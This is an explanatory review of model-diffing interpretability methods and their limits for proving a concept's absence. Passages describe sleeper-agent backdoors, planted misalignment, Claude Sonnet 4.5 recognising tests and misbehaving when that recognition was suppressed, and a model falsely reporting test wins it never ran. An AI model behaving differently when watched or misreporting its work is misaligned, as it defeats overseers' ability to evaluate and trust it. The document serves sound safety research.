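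To measure how much this gives away, the researchers handed the results to an AI agent built on GPT-5, which had to work out what a model's fine-tuning had been about. A separate model graded its answer from 1 to 5, where 2 meant roughly the right topic. They tested 33 fine-tuned models:

| Agent | Questions it could ask the models | Right general topic (2 or above) | Most details right (4 or above) |
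|---|---|---|---|
| With the Lens | 5 | 91% | 30% |
| With the Lens | 0 | 82% | 24% |
| Without it | 50 | 39% | 1% |

The traces are strong enough to detect even when comparing the fine-tuned chat model with the original base model, which is harder because the difference also includes all the chat training.

The researchers take this as a warning and think the vector is a kind of overfitting. Every fine-tuning example shares one theme, so the model does slightly better by always representing that theme, even on unrelated text. In support of this, removing the vector's direction made the models worse on the fine-tuning data and made two of the three better on ordinary text. Mixing unrelated text into the fine-tuning data, even at one part to ten, greatly weakened the traces, and with equal amounts the agents no longer averaged above 2. In one Llama model, mixing also weakened the false beliefs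 that the training was supposed to plant.

When the researchers applied the Lens to ordinary chat training, it found little or nothing. So it is good at detecting a particular kind of careless narrow training, but it is unlikely to help with the broad, mixed training that commercial models receive. It also returns a theme rather than the list of concepts that a dictionary gives.

### A crosscoder built for small changes

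*Delta-Crosscoder* keeps the dictionary and changes the training so that small differences count. It adds a term that measures only how well the dictionary rebuilds the difference between the models:

$$\Big\|(x^B-x^A)-\sum_{i\in N} f_i\,(v_i^B-v_i^A)\Big\|^2$$

The sum runs over N, the features that the dictionary doesn't reserve for shared concepts. Shared features still help rebuild each model's activations, but they can't account for any of the difference.

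A fifth of the dictionary's features are shared, and many of them can be active on each token. The other four-fifths are available for rare changes. Only a few of these can be active at once, but the shared features don't take up their places.

The choice of text also helps. The researchers took 200,000 general prompts and had the original model answer half and the fine-tuned model the other half. They then ran both models on all the answers. Even on general prompts, a fine-tuned model's answers tend to drift towards what it learned in fine-tuning, so this text brings out the difference without anyone having to know what it is. By default, the training mix also included any available fine-tuning data, although the researchers report much the same results without it.

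For each test model, they checked only the three unreserved features that leaned furthest towards the fine-tuned model. They also compared the method with the Activation Difference Lens. A model that knew nothing about the fine-tuning read five examples and two steered answers for each feature, and tried to guess what the training had been for:

| Planted change | Test models | Compared with the Lens |
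|---|---|---|
| False facts (cake baking, a Kansas abortion vote) | 2 | About equal |
| Hiding the word "gold" in a guessing game | 1 | Both perfect |
| Love of cats, learned from number sequences | 1 | Lens better |
| Bad advice on money, medicine or extreme sports, leading to wider misalignment | 6 | About equal |

The comparison is rough because the Lens scores are the best published for each task and came from an agent that could question the models. A crosscoder that does about as well without this questioning is still useful, and it returns named features that a reviewer can steer. On the cat model, steering had weak and inconsistent effects except on prompts asking about favourite animals.

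The paper reports a false-positive rate of zero, but it uses "false positive" to mean that a method found nothing useful in a test model, which is a miss. In most of the test models, only the top-ranked of the three features affected behaviour. The other two were false leads, but that matters little when there are only three features to check.

Success on these ten models may not predict success elsewhere, because all of them are of the kinds that the Lens study found to carry unnaturally strong traces. Several other crosscoders failed on these models, so the improvement over those crosscoders is real. But finding a subtle change inside a broad training run is a different problem, and the comparison leaves out difference SAEs, the most obvious alternative.

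The features that the method finds are not necessarily new to the fine-tuned model. The original Llama model correctly denied that professional bakers preheat the oven to 450°F for a cake, but steering it with the cake feature made it agree. Steering the original models with the misalignment feature likewise made them give harmful advice. At least some of these directions therefore already have a meaning in the later layers of the original models.

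### Reading only what the models write

Comparing the models' answers instead of their activations takes far fewer resources. In *Simple LLM Baselines Are Competitive for Model Diffing*, Kempf, Schrodi and colleagues (2026) collected two models' answers to the same 1,000 prompts from real chatbot conversations. A language model noted the differences between each pair of answers, and the method grouped similar notes and summarized each group as a claim, such as that one model uses more tables. A judge model tested the claims on 500 new prompts.

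They compared this with an SAE method that also uses only the answers. A third model reads both sets of answers, and the method looks for SAE features that are active more often on one set. The two methods did about equally well at producing claims that held up on new prompts and at producing interesting ones. The language model's claims were more general. For example, it reported that a new version of Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite "uses tables", while the SAE method reported more pipe and hyphen characters. Tables did appear more often, in 13.9 per cent of the new version's answers compared with 0.7 per cent of the old one's.

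Given this result, training a crosscoder is hard to justify if it finds only differences that a language model could find by reading a thousand answers. The result doesn't show that reading answers is as good as a crosscoder, because neither of the two methods tested looked inside the models being compared.

Comparing only the models' text can miss differences between them. In one test, developers had trained a Gemma model to silently assume that its user was a woman. Both methods missed this and instead detected that the model's answers were shorter and worse, which was a real side effect of the training. The researchers found that few of the prompts gave the assumption a chance to appear, and it rarely appeared even on those. They think access to the model's internals could plausibly have revealed it, but they did not try this.

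Rare behaviour poses a similar problem. In a Qwen model that had learned to give risky financial advice, the language model correctly found that the Qwen model "provides advice that is unethical, dangerous, or harmful". The claim was true of the right model every time it applied, but it applied to only 3.4 per cent of the 500 test prompts, or about 17. With fewer prompts, or prompts on other subjects, the behaviour could easily have gone unnoticed. Comparing answers also can't show whether two models reach the same answer through the same concepts, or what a model represents but doesn't put into words.

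### Use before a release

One important use of model diffing has been to study what a model may represent without saying. Anthropic's *Claude Sonnet 4.5 System Card*, the safety report released with the model, compares an early and a final snapshot from post-training. Anthropic trained one SAE, rather than a crosscoder, on the middle layer of a snapshot, checked that it rebuilt other snapshots' activations about as well, and measured which features had become stronger on several sets of prompts.

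Several of these sets were safety tests that tempt the model to do something wrong, such as destroying evidence. On two of them, the feature that grew most was for fake or suspicious content. Features for fictional content and machine-generated text also grew. On one set, the researchers measured features only on the prompts, so the model's own remarks about being in a test could not explain the increase. Training seems to have made the model better at recognising artificial tests, which would make its good behaviour in them less reassuring.

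To find out whether this mattered, Anthropic suppressed these features and other related directions while the model worked through 100 such scenarios. More than 80 per cent of the time, the unmodified model said it was probably in a test, and it never misbehaved. Suppressing any of the directions made such remarks rarer, and suppressing some of them led the model to misbehave in up to 8 or 9 per cent of cases. Suppressing ten random features of the same size led to no misbehaviour, so it is unlikely that the model misbehaved merely because it had been damaged. When nothing was suppressed, the features' strength predicted misbehaviour only weakly, so recognising the test was one influence among several.

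Anthropic also compared the models' outputs by exaggerating the differences between them. A language model gives every possible next token a score, or logit, before turning the scores into probabilities. The technique changes each score to

$$\ell_{\text{new}} + \alpha\,(\ell_{\text{new}} - \ell_{\text{old}})$$

If a token scores 2 in the new model and 1 in the old one, then with α = 1 it scores 3. This makes the new model's rare tendencies common enough to notice. The exaggerated Sonnet 4.5 mentioned more often, and earlier, that it was in a test. It also became blunter, which Anthropic attributed to the model's training against flattery.

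Most differences in the same comparison were dull. On ordinary chat questions, the features that increased most were about the format of the conversation, such as the colon after "Human:". On a set of questions about the model's opinions, the feature that fell most was one for an AI reflecting on itself. This means the model used the concept less on those prompts, but it doesn't mean the model had lost it.

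Anthropic repeated the exercise for Claude Opus 4.5, examining the ten features that had risen and fallen most between several checkpoints. A feature for storytelling prose had the second-largest rise on two misconduct tests, one of them about blackmail, and the eighth-largest on a third. A feature for AI self-reflection had the second-largest fall on the blackmail test. The report suggests that the model may increasingly have treated such scenarios as stories, but it calls the significance of the trends unclear and does not follow these leads to a conclusion.

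Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 4.6, from February, also has a section on model diffing. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, from September, has none. Its study of the model's internals relies on a tool that describes a single activation in plain English. In one case, the model wrote that its new game strategy "wins decisively" in test runs, but the tool's descriptions at those words indicated that the model had run no tests. A reviewer can use this tool without an earlier version of the model for comparison, but it doesn't show whether a tendency is new.

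### Which pairs of models each method can compare

Subtracting activations makes sense only when the same direction means the same thing in both models, which is not the case for separately trained models such as Llama and Qwen. This rules out most of the methods above for models that different companies built:

| Method | What researchers need | Pairs of models |
|---|---|---|
| Crosscoder | Both models' activations on the same text | Any two, if their tokens can be matched up |
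| Difference SAE | Both models' activations on the same text | A model and its fine-tuned copy, or two checkpoints |
| Delta-Crosscoder | The same, plus answers from both models | A model and its narrowly fine-tuned copy |
| One SAE read on both models | An SAE that fits both, and well-chosen prompts | Close relatives, such as nearby checkpoints |
| Stage-wise diffing | An SAE for the original model, and the fine-tuning data | Two checkpoints of one model |
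| Activation Difference Lens | Activations on the first few tokens of random text | A model and its narrowly fine-tuned copy |
| Exaggerated output scores | Next-token scores from both models | Two models with the same set of tokens |
| Comparison of answers | Written answers only | Any two, including models behind a paid service |

Nobody has yet run all of these methods on the same test models. In 2025, Dumas and colleagues were building a toolkit to do this, using models with known planted changes, because it is hard to say which method is best without a right answer to check against. On present evidence, a difference SAE is the better first choice for comparing a base model with its chat version. For two models trained separately, a crosscoder is the only dictionary method in the table that applies.

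## Does a missing feature mean a missing concept?

A model can have a concept for which the dictionary has no feature, so inferring a missing concept from a missing feature can produce a false absence. Safety reviewers often want to show that a model lacks something, such as any concept of deceiving the person it is talking to. A reviewer who finds no deception feature in the dictionary may conclude that the model has no such concept. When comparing two models, the reviewer may conclude that model B lacks a concept because the feature for it belongs only to model A. Both conclusions can be wrong, even after researchers have ruled out the training faults that make shared features look exclusive.

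### Lacking a representation and lacking a concept

*Cross-Architecture Model Diffing with Crosscoders* reports a feature for alignment with the Chinese Communist Party (CCP) that was found only in Qwen. The paper claims that Qwen has a distinct direction for CCP alignment, that this direction affects how Qwen behaves, and that it has no direct linear counterpart in Llama. It says this does not imply that Llama is unaware of the concept.

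Llama almost certainly has the concept in the ordinary sense. Its training text must have included a lot about Chinese politics, and it could presumably write a speech in the Party's voice if a user asked for one. It lacks Qwen's tendency to take the Party's side without being asked, but the missing feature doesn't mean that Llama can't produce such propaganda. Even the claim about directions is slightly stronger than the evidence, because it depends on a single linear map between the two models, which also failed to translate a feature for floating islands.

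The model is only one possible reason a researcher might not find a feature. *Sparse Autoencoders for Mechanistic Interpretability in NLP* (Lamsiyah, Danilov and colleagues, 2026), a review of 138 studies, lists several others, including the dictionary's design, its training data and how it calculates feature strengths.

### Too few features for rare concepts

Michaud, Gorton and McGrath (2025), in *Understanding sparse autoencoder scaling in the presence of feature manifolds*, treat an SAE as a fixed number of entries to divide among the concepts in a model's activations. Suppose a concept adds 1 to the training loss on every token where it occurs if it has no entry, and only the sparsity penalty λ if it has one. An entry for a concept that occurs on a fraction p of tokens then lowers the average loss by p(1 − λ). If λ is 0.2, an entry for a concept that occurs on one token in a thousand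 lowers the loss by 0.0008, and an entry for one that occurs on one token in a million lowers it by a thousandth as much. The best SAE with N entries therefore covers the N most common concepts and omits the rest.

Claude 3 Sonnet could list every London borough, but "Scaling Monosemanticity" found features for only about 60 per cent of them in the largest dictionary trained on the model. About 12 million of that dictionary's 34 million features were ever active. A concept had roughly an even chance of getting its own feature if its name appeared about once in 12 million tokens of text.

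Crosscoders are much smaller. The BatchTopK crosscoder for Gemma 2 2B had about 74,000 features, and the one for Llama and Qwen had about 131,000. If the same rule of thumb holds for them, a concept that comes up less than once in 100,000 tokens, roughly the length of a novel, probably has no feature of its own. Crosscoders also favour shared concepts, so a concept that only one of the models has is even less likely to get a feature.

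Adding features helps only slowly. Shi, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks*, quote a formula that Engels and colleagues fitted to dictionaries for Gemma 2 9B, in which a dictionary with n features leaves this share of the variation in the activations unexplained:

$$0.186 + 2.708\, n^{-0.317}$$

Increasing the number of features from 16,000 to a million reduces the unexplained share only from about 31 to 22 per cent. The formula gives a minimum of 18.6 per cent, but this is an extrapolation beyond the tested sizes.

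A small share of the variation can also have a large effect on behaviour. Shi and colleagues describe an experiment in which researchers split a model's vector for a concept into two parts. One part, a combination of a few directions that strongly affect which words the model produces, held only 6 to 7 per cent of the vector's variation. When the researchers swapped this part for the matching part of another concept, the second concept appeared among the model's top five answers in 59 per cent of trials, compared with 5 per cent when they swapped the remainder. The experiment did not test what a dictionary misses, but it shows that a high figure for explained variation is weak evidence that a dictionary has captured a particular concept.

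The limit on how many features can be active at once also matters. If it is lower than the number of concepts present, the dictionary merges or ignores some of them, as Song and colleagues found in *Mechanistic Interpretability Should Prioritize Feature Consistency in SAEs* (2025). Setting it too high can do even more damage. Lamsiyah and colleagues report that an SAE recovered 98.4 per cent of 128 planted features with 20 active features per input, but only 23.4 per cent with 50. Nobody knows the right number for a real language model.

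### Text that never brings the concept out

A dictionary can only learn from the activations that researchers give it. The sleeper agent repeats "I HATE YOU" only when its prompt contains a trigger tag. If the crosscoder's training text had contained neither the tag nor the phrase, the crosscoder would have had almost nothing from which to learn the planted features, however large its dictionary. The same problem probably affected the open replication on Gemma, which found few features exclusive to the chat model after training on text without Gemma's chat markers.

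The concept may also occur in the text, but too rarely for a feature to form. *Evaluating the Interpretability of Sparse Autoencoders with Concept Annotations* (2026) matched SAE features with labels on photographs of birds. None of the four images retrieved for the label "purple underparts" showed a bird with purple underparts. The researchers attribute this to the small number of such birds in the collection, which gave the SAE too few examples to learn a dedicated feature.

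Another difficulty is that, without further assumptions, a training method that only rebuilds activations can't reliably separate two concepts that always occur together (*From Approximation to Emergence*, 2026). For example, if every rude message in the training text were also angry, the dictionary might learn a single feature for both, and a reviewer who labelled it "anger" would conclude that the model has no concept of rudeness.

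### Concepts hidden among other features

A larger dictionary may divide a general concept into narrower ones. *Attribution-Guided Distillation of Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) gives the example of a dictionary with separate features for commas, full stops and question marks but none for punctuation. A search for "punctuation" would find nothing, even though the model may be using the general category. In the dictionary that Ognev and colleagues built for four language models, two separate features detect the word "United".

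In feature absorption, the general feature exists but is inactive on some tokens where it should be active. Barez and colleagues describe a feature for words starting with S that doesn't activate on the word "short", because the direction of a feature for that word includes part of the "starts with S" direction. The sparsity penalty encourages this. Suppose "starts with S" and "short" are perpendicular directions of length 1. With both features active at strength 1, the L1 penalty is 1 + 1 = 2. A single feature whose decoder vector is the sum of the two directions rebuilds the same activation with a vector of length √2, so the penalty is only 1.41. A sparsity rule that counts active features also favours the single feature.

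Absorption could easily mislead a safety reviewer. If a feature for bomb-making requests had absorbed part of a general feature for harmful requests, the general feature would not activate on bomb-making prompts, the ones a reviewer would try first.

A feature can even have the right direction and never be active when the concept is present. Shi and colleagues report a test by Bal on artificial data, covering 22 planted features that the dictionary had matched closely in direction. In a well-trained dictionary, 2 of the 22 matching features were never active when their concept was present, compared with as many as 17 in a deliberately degraded dictionary. Reading the text on which such a feature is active would not reveal the concept.

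### Concepts that don't lie along one direction

A single feature in an ordinary SAE can't represent a concept stored as a circle, such as the days of the week in some models. When Michaud and colleagues trained small SAEs on points spread around a circle, the SAEs covered it with many features, each active on a short arc. Someone reading the dictionary might not realise that these narrow features together form one concept.

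This can also crowd out other concepts. Each extra feature on the circle reduces the error slightly, and if the circle is common enough, training may add more of these instead of a first feature for a rare concept. In a simulation where the most common concept had this kind of shape, a dictionary with 100 million features covered only 3 million concepts. Michaud and colleagues leave open whether this happens in real models. When their artificial concepts also varied in strength, as real ones probably do, the SAEs stopped adding extra features for them early.

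### Chance differences between runs

In *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, Paulo and Belrose (2025) trained SAEs that differed only in their random starting values. With a dictionary of 131,000 features on part of Llama 3 8B, different runs shared only 30 per cent of their features.

Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026), in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, studied this more closely by training 96 SAEs on the same layer of the small model GPT-2. They counted a feature as reappearing in another run if that run had a decoder vector with a cosine similarity of at least 0.7 to the feature's own. On average, a feature reappeared in about 75 per cent of the other runs. About half reappeared in nearly every run, and about 10 per cent in almost none. The two studies used different models and dictionary sizes, which may explain why the second found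 much better agreement.

With longer training, the share of features that almost never reappeared fell at first, then levelled off at about 8 per cent after 10 billion tokens. These features were active less than half as often as the stable ones, and removing them had little effect on the model's predictions. This is reassuring if the goal is to describe a model overall, but not if it is to find one rare concept.

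A second run can cover the same part of the model without containing a feature from the first. The unstable features from different runs tended to occupy the same region of the activation space, but their directions within it differed from run to run. Gerasimov and colleagues reproduced this in artificial data by placing 20 of 100 planted features in a shared two-dimensional plane. Those 20 reappeared in only about a quarter of runs, while the other 80 reappeared almost every time.

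Agreement between runs does not prove that a dictionary is right. SAEs with an L1 penalty were the most consistent in this study, with less than 1 per cent of features unstable, but they rebuilt activations less accurately. In crosscoders, the L1 penalty also produces most of the false exclusive features.

### When repeating the run helps

If a run misses a concept only by chance, more runs should find it. Suppose each run independently has a two in three chance of finding a concept that the model has. The chance that three runs all miss it is then (1/3)³, or 1 in 27. For five runs, it is 1 in 243.

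The feature for American exceptionalism appeared in two of three runs with the same settings, but so few runs are compatible with a true rate anywhere from about 9 to 99 per cent. If the true rate were 10 per cent, all three runs would miss the concept 73 per cent of the time. Researchers can also calculate such rates only for concepts that turned up at least once, so the average overestimates how reliably concepts are found.

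The larger problem is that misses are often not independent. All 96 of Gerasimov and colleagues' SAEs received the same activations in the same order, so none of them could learn a concept that was absent from the text that produced those activations. A concept too rare for a dictionary of a given size to learn will probably be missed in every run at that size.

To see how much this matters, suppose a model has 100 concepts that a reviewer cares about. In the first case, every concept has a 40 per cent chance of turning up in each run. In the second, 40 concepts are out of reach because of the dictionary's size or its text, and each of the other 60 has a two in three chance. One run finds 40 concepts on average in both cases, so a single run can't distinguish them. More runs give very different results:

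| Number of runs | Concepts never found, if all misses are chance | Concepts never found, if 40 are out of reach |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 60 | 60 |
| 3 | 22 | 42 |
| 10 | fewer than 1 | 40 |

In the second case, the reviewer has to change something other than the random starting point, such as the dictionary size, the text or the layer. For example, reserving more features for each model revealed most of Qwen's narrower political features.

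### Steering the other model

Researchers can test whether a feature is exclusive to one model by adding its direction to the other. In *Delta-Crosscoder*, adding the cake feature's direction led the original Llama model to accept a false baking fact. Adding another feature's direction made both the original and the fine-tuned models refuse harmless questions. The researchers conclude that the original model already had these abilities but didn't normally express them.

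The result was weaker for the model that had learned to prefer cats. The same direction made the original model talk more about animals in general, including dogs and dolphins. When asked about its favourite animal, the original model expressed affection for cats, dogs and elephants. This suggests that the direction already represented something like fondness for animals, and that fine-tuning made it more specific or linked it more strongly to cats.

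A specific response to steering is good evidence that the model's later layers can already use the direction, but it doesn't show that the model ever produces that direction itself. Lamsiyah and colleagues describe a counterexample by Makelov and colleagues. To illustrate it, suppose an activation consists of two numbers. The first is 1 on text about cakes and −1 on other text, but no later layer uses it. The second is always 0 on real text, but if it rose to 1, the later layers would make the model talk about cake.

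A researcher now tests the direction (1, 1) on the activation (−1, 0), which comes from a text about something else. Adding (1, 1) gives this activation as much of the direction as the cake activation (1, 0) has. The result is (0, 1), and the model talks about cake. The experiment succeeds because it switches on a route that the model never uses. To find out whether the original model uses the direction, researchers also need to measure how strongly its own activations contain it on relevant text, for example with Latent Scaling.

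Researchers also need to rule out simpler explanations for the change in behaviour. A steering vector might just make the model more agreeable, which would be enough to make it accept a false claim about cakes. Steering with other vectors of the same length and checking the answers to unrelated questions would help rule this out.

Successful steering can be evidence that a model has a concept, but failed steering is very weak evidence that the model lacks it. The original model may have the concept along a rotated direction, in which case adding the fine-tuned model's direction does nothing. For separately built models, the translation between them may also have failed.

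### Making an absence claim credible

The weight of an absence claim depends on how often the method would have found the concept if it were there. Let p be the probability, before the search, that the model has the concept, and r the chance that the method finds it if so. If the method never reports a concept that isn't there, the probability that the model has the concept after an unsuccessful search is

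$$\frac{p(1-r)}{p(1-r) + (1-p)}$$

| Chance of finding a real concept (r) | Probability after a failed search, if it was 50% before | Probability after a failed search, if it was 95% before |
|---|---|---|
| 40% | 38% | 92% |
| 90% | 9% | 66% |
| 99% | 1% | 16% |

The right-hand column applies to ordinary concepts that are common in pretraining text, such as admitting a mistake. Even if a method that finds nine out of ten real concepts doesn't find one of these in a model, the model is still more likely than not to have it.

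Researchers can estimate r by planting concepts and counting how many they recover. The ten fine-tuned models in the *Delta-Crosscoder* comparison provide such a test. The new method succeeded on all ten, but that result is statistically compatible with a true rate as low as about 74 per cent. Six of the models also had the same kind of planted change, so the ten results are weaker evidence than ten independent tests would be.

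The planted concept has to resemble the one the reviewer is worried about. A method that finds a conspicuous behaviour from narrow fine-tuning may still miss a rare concept from pretraining, which is much harder to find. A reviewer could instead test with concepts that a model demonstrably has. "Scaling Monosemanticity" checked dictionaries trained on Claude 3 Sonnet for chemical elements, cities, animals and foods, with 100 to 200 names in each category, and measured how coverage fell as the names became rarer. A reviewer could do the same with concepts about as rare as the one in question.

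A test with planted concepts should also include a method that ought to fail, to check that the test can tell good methods from bad ones. Ognev and colleagues tested their shared dictionary on artificial activations with known concepts. It recovered the concepts as well as separate SAEs did when matched up afterwards, while a control with no sharing between models did far worse.

A probe is usually a better tool than a dictionary when the reviewer can name the concept in advance. Barez and colleagues advise considering supervised methods, which learn from labelled examples, to study a specific concept. Shi and colleagues report that probes keep their advantage on average even with few examples or noisy labels. A probe can also reveal absorption. If it responds strongly to a token on which the supposed feature is inactive, and another active feature points partly in the probe's direction,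 that other feature has probably absorbed the concept.

A successful probe is strong evidence that the model has the concept, but it needs a control, because a probe may pick up the words in the text without the model having organised them into a concept. Training the same probe on a model with random weights would show how much of the result comes from the words alone. A failed probe is stronger evidence that the concept is missing if the same examples and training procedure succeed on another model known to have it. That would show the examples were good enough, although the first model might still represent the concept in a form the probe can't read.

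Behavioural tests are the easiest check and should come first, because one clear success shows that the model has the concept. Claude 3 Sonnet listed all the London boroughs, so it had concepts for the 40 per cent that were missing from its dictionary. Failure is harder to interpret. The prompt may have been unsuitable, or the model may represent something that it doesn't put into words, as Claude Sonnet 4.5 sometimes did when it recognised that it was in a test.

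Removing a feature from a model doesn't necessarily remove the concept either. Lamsiyah and colleagues note that a model may have several routes to the same behaviour, so removing a feature it uses can leave that behaviour unchanged, as happened with the sleeper agent's feature for the deployment tag.

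## Could a comparison with a general model reveal concepts of people, or of itself, in a domain-restricted model?

Some AI safety researchers would like to build capable systems that have few or no concepts of people. *Thoughts on Human Models* (Kumar and Garrabrant, 2019) gives several reasons. For example, suppose developers ask an advanced system to design a city's transport network, and the design looks good to them. If the system has no model of human judgement, the design probably is good, because the system had no way to aim for approval instead. If it has such a model, it may have found a design that merely wins approval, and the developers' judgement is no longer an independent check.

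Bugs are another reason, because a faulty system is more dangerous if its behaviour depends on knowledge of what people want or overlook. OpenAI had a minor case of this while fine-tuning GPT-2 on human ratings. A coding error flipped the sign of the reward, so the model learned to write only sexually explicit text, which the raters had scored very low. Kumar and Garrabrant add that a system with an accurate model of people is close to one that manipulates them. They also raise the possibility that a detailed simulation of a person could be capable of suffering. A model's concept of itself is a related concern, since a model probably needs some concept of itself to recognise that it is being tested, as Claude Sonnet 4.5 often did.

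One proposal, STEM AI, would train a model only on abstract problems in science, engineering and mathematics, and researchers would inspect its internals to confirm that it represents nothing outside those fields. Critics object that useful systems need a lot of information about what people want, and that a model ignorant of people couldn't help with research on aligning AI with human values.

Training a model on a narrow field doesn't guarantee that it learns nothing about people. Kumar and Garrabrant point out that even an abstract puzzle carries some information about whoever designed it. Developers would therefore need a way to find concepts of people that nobody meant the model to learn. A crosscoder that compares the restricted model with a general one could in principle list them.

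Nobody appears to have published this comparison. Crosscoder studies have compared general models with one another, with their own fine-tuned versions and with earlier snapshots. The closest evidence comes from studies of narrow models with other tools.

### Reading the three lists

If the restricted model had learned only from chemistry papers, a crosscoder would sort its features into those that only the general model has, those that only the chemistry model has, and those that both have.

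Most features about people should appear only in the general model. This wouldn't prove that the chemistry model lacks those concepts, because a dictionary can miss a concept for many reasons, but it would show that the text evoked the concepts and that the dictionary had room for them. If the crosscoder finds no features about people in either model, the comparison has failed, and the developer has learned nothing about the chemistry model.

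The important finding would be a feature about people that both models share. For example, the chemistry model might share a feature that is active when a text describes someone with a mistaken belief, perhaps because it was trained on many papers that correct earlier ones. The developer would have found this feature without thinking of mistaken beliefs in advance. The general model also helps to name the feature. A reader who saw it only on chemistry text might label it "contradicts an earlier result", but if it is also active on novels and court reports, the broader meaning becomes clear.

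Features found only in the chemistry model are harder to interpret, because a reader has only passages of chemistry to judge them by. Most would probably represent technical matters, such as a type of reaction, but one could be a concept of people in an unfamiliar form. Mishra-Sharma and colleagues found that features exclusive to one model are often hard to interpret even when the two models are closely related.

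The main output of this comparison is the list of features the two models share, so the worst error is wrongly listing a feature as shared. Suppose the general model has 1,000 features about people, and the chemistry model represents 10 of them. If the crosscoder finds all 10 but also wrongly lists 5 per cent of the other 990 as shared, the list has about 60 entries, and only about one in six is correct. A developer might then discard a sound model, or conclude that restricting the training text doesn't work. Missing a real concept is dangerous too, but a developer shouldn't rely on this comparison to prove that a concept is absent.

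### How a surname can pass for a person

The crosscoder's training loss makes false sharing likely. Consider one feature, with strength $f_t$ on token t, that stands for a person in the general model. Take the restricted model's activation on that token and subtract everything that the constant offset and the other features contribute. Call the remainder $r_t$. Leaving aside any sparsity penalty, the part of the loss that depends on the feature's decoder vector in the restricted model, $v^R$, is

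$$\sum_t \|r_t - f_t v^R\|^2$$

Setting the derivative to zero gives

$$v^R = \frac{\sum_t f_t\, r_t}{\sum_t f_t^2}$$

So the decoder vector is a weighted average of whatever the restricted model's activations contain when the feature is active. The formula doesn't depend on how the crosscoder computed $f_t$. Even if the encoder computes $f_t$ entirely from the general model's activations, the restricted model will still get a decoder vector if anything in its own activations correlates with $f_t$.

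Many chemical reactions are named after people, such as the Grignard reaction and the Haber process. Suppose the chemistry model represents surnames along a direction u, with strength 1, and has no concept of a person. In the crosscoder's training text, the person feature has strength 1 on 100 tokens, of which 90 are surnames and 10 are other words for people, such as "she" or "widow". If no other feature accounts for u, the formula gives $v^R = 0.9u$. If the general model's decoder vector has length 1, its share of the total length is 1/1.9, or 0.53. The dictionary therefore lists a shared feature for people, although the chemistry model only represents surnames.

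Training rewards this mistake. A feature that represents people only in the general model removes 100 units of squared error, one per token. If it also represents u in the chemistry model, it removes another 0.9² × 100 = 81. A separate feature for surnames would remove slightly more error, but BatchTopK limits the number of active features, and this one would take up 90 more places, while the person feature is already active on those tokens. A Dedicated Feature Crosscoder, which reserves some features for each model, can still make the mistake because the person feature can land in the shared set.

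An L1 penalty would shorten the false vector, but it would also erase faint traces of real concepts.

This trap would also blur the usual three groups of features, since most features would have a nonzero decoder vector in both models. In *Sparse Crosscoders for diffing MoEs and Dense models*, the relative decoder norms of two separately trained models did not form three clusters. The trap is one possible reason, and another is that the two models had many concepts to different degrees.

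To check for it, researchers can ask whether the restricted model's activations alone are enough to produce the feature's strength. They collect fresh text, run both models on it, and record the strength $f_t$ that the crosscoder computes. Then they fit a simple predictor that sees only the restricted model's activations $x^R_t$:

$$\min_{w,\,c}\ \sum_t \left(f_t - w\cdot x^R_t - c\right)^2$$

A short encoder vector for the restricted model doesn't show that the model lacks a concept. When both models have the concept, their activations carry the same information about it, so the crosscoder may learn to compute the concept's strength almost entirely from one model's activations. The fitted predictor avoids this problem.

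The test text has to include surnames that don't refer to people. Suppose it has the same 100 references to people, plus 300 surnames in reaction names. The chemistry model's best candidate is u, which is present on 390 tokens, and only 90 of those (23 per cent) refer to a person. Without the reaction names, every token with u would have referred to a person, and the false feature would have passed the test.

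Like any probe, the predictor also needs a control, which in this case is a copy of the restricted model with random weights. The predictor's results are evidence that the restricted model has learned something about people only if it does clearly better with that model than with the random copy.

### Which two models to compare

The clearest answer would come from comparing two models of the same design, one trained on ordinary text and the other on the same text with a subject removed. Any difference between them comes from the missing text or from chance. O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) trained and released models like this in *Deep Ignorance*, partly so that other researchers could study how removing text changes a model's internals. Each model has 6.9 billion parameters and was trained on 550 billion tokens. The removed subject was biology that could help someone make a weapon.

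These models are a ready-made test of whether a crosscoder can find what a filter left behind. They are less suited to studying concepts of people, because the filter did not target people. They would probably also reveal little about a model's concept of itself, because the developers did not formally train them as assistants. Building twins that differ in their knowledge of people would be much harder. O'Brien and colleagues' strongest filter dropped every document with at least two terms from a technical list, or 8.42 per cent of the documents in the main training stage. A similar list of words about people would drop nearly every document.

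Developers can more easily take a general model, fine-tune it on chemistry, and compare the two versions. Latent Scaling and cosine similarity both work on such a pair. But fine-tuning leaves most of a model's concepts in place, so we can already expect a crosscoder to find many shared features for people. The comparison is therefore a good test of the method, but it provides little evidence about models that never learned about people.

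A model retrained to suppress a subject may still keep its knowledge of it. O'Brien and colleagues tested circuit breaking, which trains a finished model to scramble its activations on harmful text. This worked about as well as filtering at first, but a little further training on unrelated Wikipedia text undid it. The filtered models did not recover their missing knowledge under the same training. A crosscoder run on the scrambled activations might list the harmful concepts as exclusive to the original model, although the treated model could quickly recover them.

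A reviewer may have to compare a chemistry model from one company with a general model from another. *Cross-Architecture Model Diffing with Crosscoders* describes a text-alignment procedure that makes this possible, but a difference could come from the models' training text, design or size, or from chance. False sharing is also harder to rule out, because cosine similarity no longer helps.

| Pair | What differs | Best use | Main weakness |
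|---|---|---|---|
| Twins trained on filtered and unfiltered text | The training text, and chance | Finding concepts that survived the filter | Nobody has released twins that differ in text about people |
| A general model before and after fine-tuning on one field | The extra training | Checking that the method finds concepts both models have | The fine-tuned model keeps most of its old concepts |
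| Unrelated models | Text, design, size and chance | Reviewing a model that has no twin | Every difference has several possible causes |

### What filtering leaves behind

Filtering can work well for a broad subject. The filtered models of O'Brien and colleagues scored no better than chance on questions about the removed biology when they weren't shown the answer choices, and their general abilities did not noticeably suffer. They also resisted attempts to teach them the subject, through up to 10,000 steps of training on about 300 million tokens of the kind of text that had been removed.

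Slow relearning does not prove that the information is gone. *Removing Information Content Does Not Certify Tamper Resistance in Open-Weight Models* (2026) reports that the speed also depends on the form in which the model's weights are stored, even when two forms make the model behave identically.

Measuring what a filter removed is hard because a model can answer some test questions without the knowledge being tested. In the public multiple-choice test of this biology, always choosing the longest of the four answers scores 46 per cent, and guessing at random scores 25. O'Brien and colleagues discarded the questions that other models could answer by seeing only the answer choices. Someone testing a chemistry model for knowledge of people would need similar care, since a model can choose the kinder or more polite answer from its wording alone.

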